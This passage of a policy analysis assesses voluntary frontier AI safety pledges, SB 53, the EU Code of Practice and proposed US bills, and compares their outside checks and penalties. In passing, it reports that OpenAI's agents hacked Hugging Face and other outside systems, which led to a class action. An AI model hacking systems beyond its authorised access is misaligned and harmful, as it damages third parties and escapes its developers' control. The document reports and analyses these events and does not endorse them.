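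It is harder to show that lawmakers learned what works. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators call published frameworks an industry best practice but say that not all developers report enough. They had learned from the voluntary period that reporting was uneven, but not which thresholds or safeguards reduce risk, because hardly anyone had evidence on that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described most risk-management initiatives as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to require some practices by law.

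Lawmakers therefore took over mostly the format. That may still have been sensible. Ziosi and colleagues argue that governments may lock in poor rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose more. On this view, the law continued the trial and made participation compulsory for the largest companies.

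Enforcement is at an early stage. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still writing about the choices California faced as it began implementing the policy, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Because the required level of detail was still undecided, the state was unlikely to have fined a company over a vague framework by then.

A private lawsuit has moved faster. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' hack of Hugging Face. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a computer-crime law, and they apparently also rely on SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. A win for them would not be a penalty for breaking a framework, because only the attorney general can seek such penalties.

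Some official documents cite the trackers. ITU's 2025 governance report, for instance, repeated The Midas Project's figures. But ITU was describing the state of AI governance, not making rules, so the citation doesn't show whether the trackers' verdicts helped persuade anybody to vote for these laws.

The dates are evidence against the idea that the trackers influenced the EU's Code. Its first draft, from November 2024, already included a Safety and Security Framework, three months before The Midas Project graded companies on the Paris deadline. California passed SB 53 later, in September 2025, and its legislators' complaint about uneven reporting matches what the trackers had found. The legislators could also have reached that view by reading the frameworks themselves. It is plausible that the trackers influenced them, but this is an inference from timing and similar wording.

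This argument has the most support of the three. Lawmakers in two large jurisdictions copied the voluntary frameworks. The Seoul commitments only partly explain this, because the EU had decided to regulate before any company signed them.

### Credit without obligation

The critics' argument also has four steps:

1. A company gets praise and influence as soon as it signs.
2. Breaking the promise later costs it little.
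3. A company can therefore benefit from a promise it does not keep.
4. Governments and the public, reassured, ask for less than they otherwise would.

British ministers announced the Seoul commitments as a "historic first" before any of the new frameworks existed. Google DeepMind later cited those commitments in its defence when parliamentarians accused it of a breach.

Companies have also claimed to have kept their White House promises. Wang and colleagues checked these claims against the evidence and sometimes disagreed with them. Salesforce said its rewards for reporting flaws fulfilled one promise, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with governments and other companies.

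Companies that broke their Seoul promises also faced few consequences. Governments did not publish a list of the signatories that missed the deadline, let alone penalise them. The scrutiny came from nonprofits and journalists, and it fell mostly on famous companies. Google had to answer questions about a late model card, while the Technology Innovation Institute, which had no framework on METR's list, attracted far less attention.

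It is unclear how much such companies gained. They shared in the good publicity of May 2024, but there is no evidence that Inflection AI, for example, won a customer or avoided a rule by signing.

The claim that promises delay regulation is the most serious of the four and the hardest to prove. The EU and California legislated despite the promises. Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful models, but a year later ministers were answering parliamentary questions by pointing to the companies' voluntary agreements. No one knows whether they would have legislated sooner without those agreements to cite.

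In the United States, Duball describes the companies' latest pledge, made at the White House in September 2026, as a stopgap for federal legislation that President Trump opposes. The pledge is probably more a result of his opposition than a cause of it. At the event, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). OpenAI's framework had received the second-highest score in SaferAI's study.

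Voluntary promises are also useful to their critics, who tend to overlook this. PauseAI UK could accuse Google of breaking a promise only because Google had made one, and the Paris deadline made it possible to name companies that had published nothing. Companies get unearned credit for a promise mainly when it is too vague to check or when nobody checks it. A few small organisations with no official role checked the Seoul commitments.

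### New pledges in late 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and had a framework on METR's list, so the new pledge did not bring in any new companies.

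The Joint Commitment fits on one page and has four points. Companies are to adopt internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Outsiders are to assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board is to review reports on progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

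This goes further than Seoul on outside checks, since Seoul did not require an external audit. It seems to go less far on the central question of when to stop, because none of the four points, as Duball summarises them, includes a threshold above which a company must not develop or release a model.

The pledge originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

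These dates make it easy to see which companies have hired an auditor, much as the Paris deadline made it easy to see which had published a framework. But there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The auditor will arrive a month before the standards are due and could do useful work in that time, such as advising on what to measure. But the company writes the standards itself, so a company that sets undemanding ones may find the audit easy to pass.

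In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the pledge in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the pledge a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

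Other federal measures from 2026 are also voluntary. A June order lets companies give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

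The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are less demanding than any of these. King Charles brought AI leaders together at his Scottish estate in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, then led confidential talks on the text. The companies that took part included Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the ten principles, AI should serve people and the environment, and humans should stay responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

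The foundation says the principles are meant to encourage a human-centred approach, not to regulate. Faisal notes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) that they have no enforcement mechanism and no list of signatories. Without signatories, a tracker would have no one to grade, whereas with the Seoul commitments outsiders could at least tell which company had promised what.

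### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing self-policing with a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

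| | Outside check | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Company explains outsiders' role, "if at all" | Bad publicity |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Company describes its use of outside assessors; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Joint Commitment | External auditor and independent board committee | Bad publicity |
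| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | A blocked model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Federal approval before an advanced model's release | A blocked model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | A blocked model; liability for a model's unintended actions |

The MONITOR Act would make the biggest difference to cases like Google's in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its safety results a month later, which it could not have done if it had first needed approval based on those results. The SAFE AI Act would address a different gap by letting evaluators inside a company see how it uses a model before releasing it. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given that METR's reviews were behind the newest model within months.

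*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, also calls for independent examiners inside companies, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

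Governments took on much the same task in Seoul. If federal agencies completed it, companies would no longer choose their own thresholds. But the agencies would have the same trouble with ambiguous tests that Anthropic had, and they would know less about the models. Ziosi and colleagues cite this gap in expertise as a reason to let companies design their own practices first.

Any of these bills would also have to pass, and Trump still opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological change and a lack of consensus have made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete.
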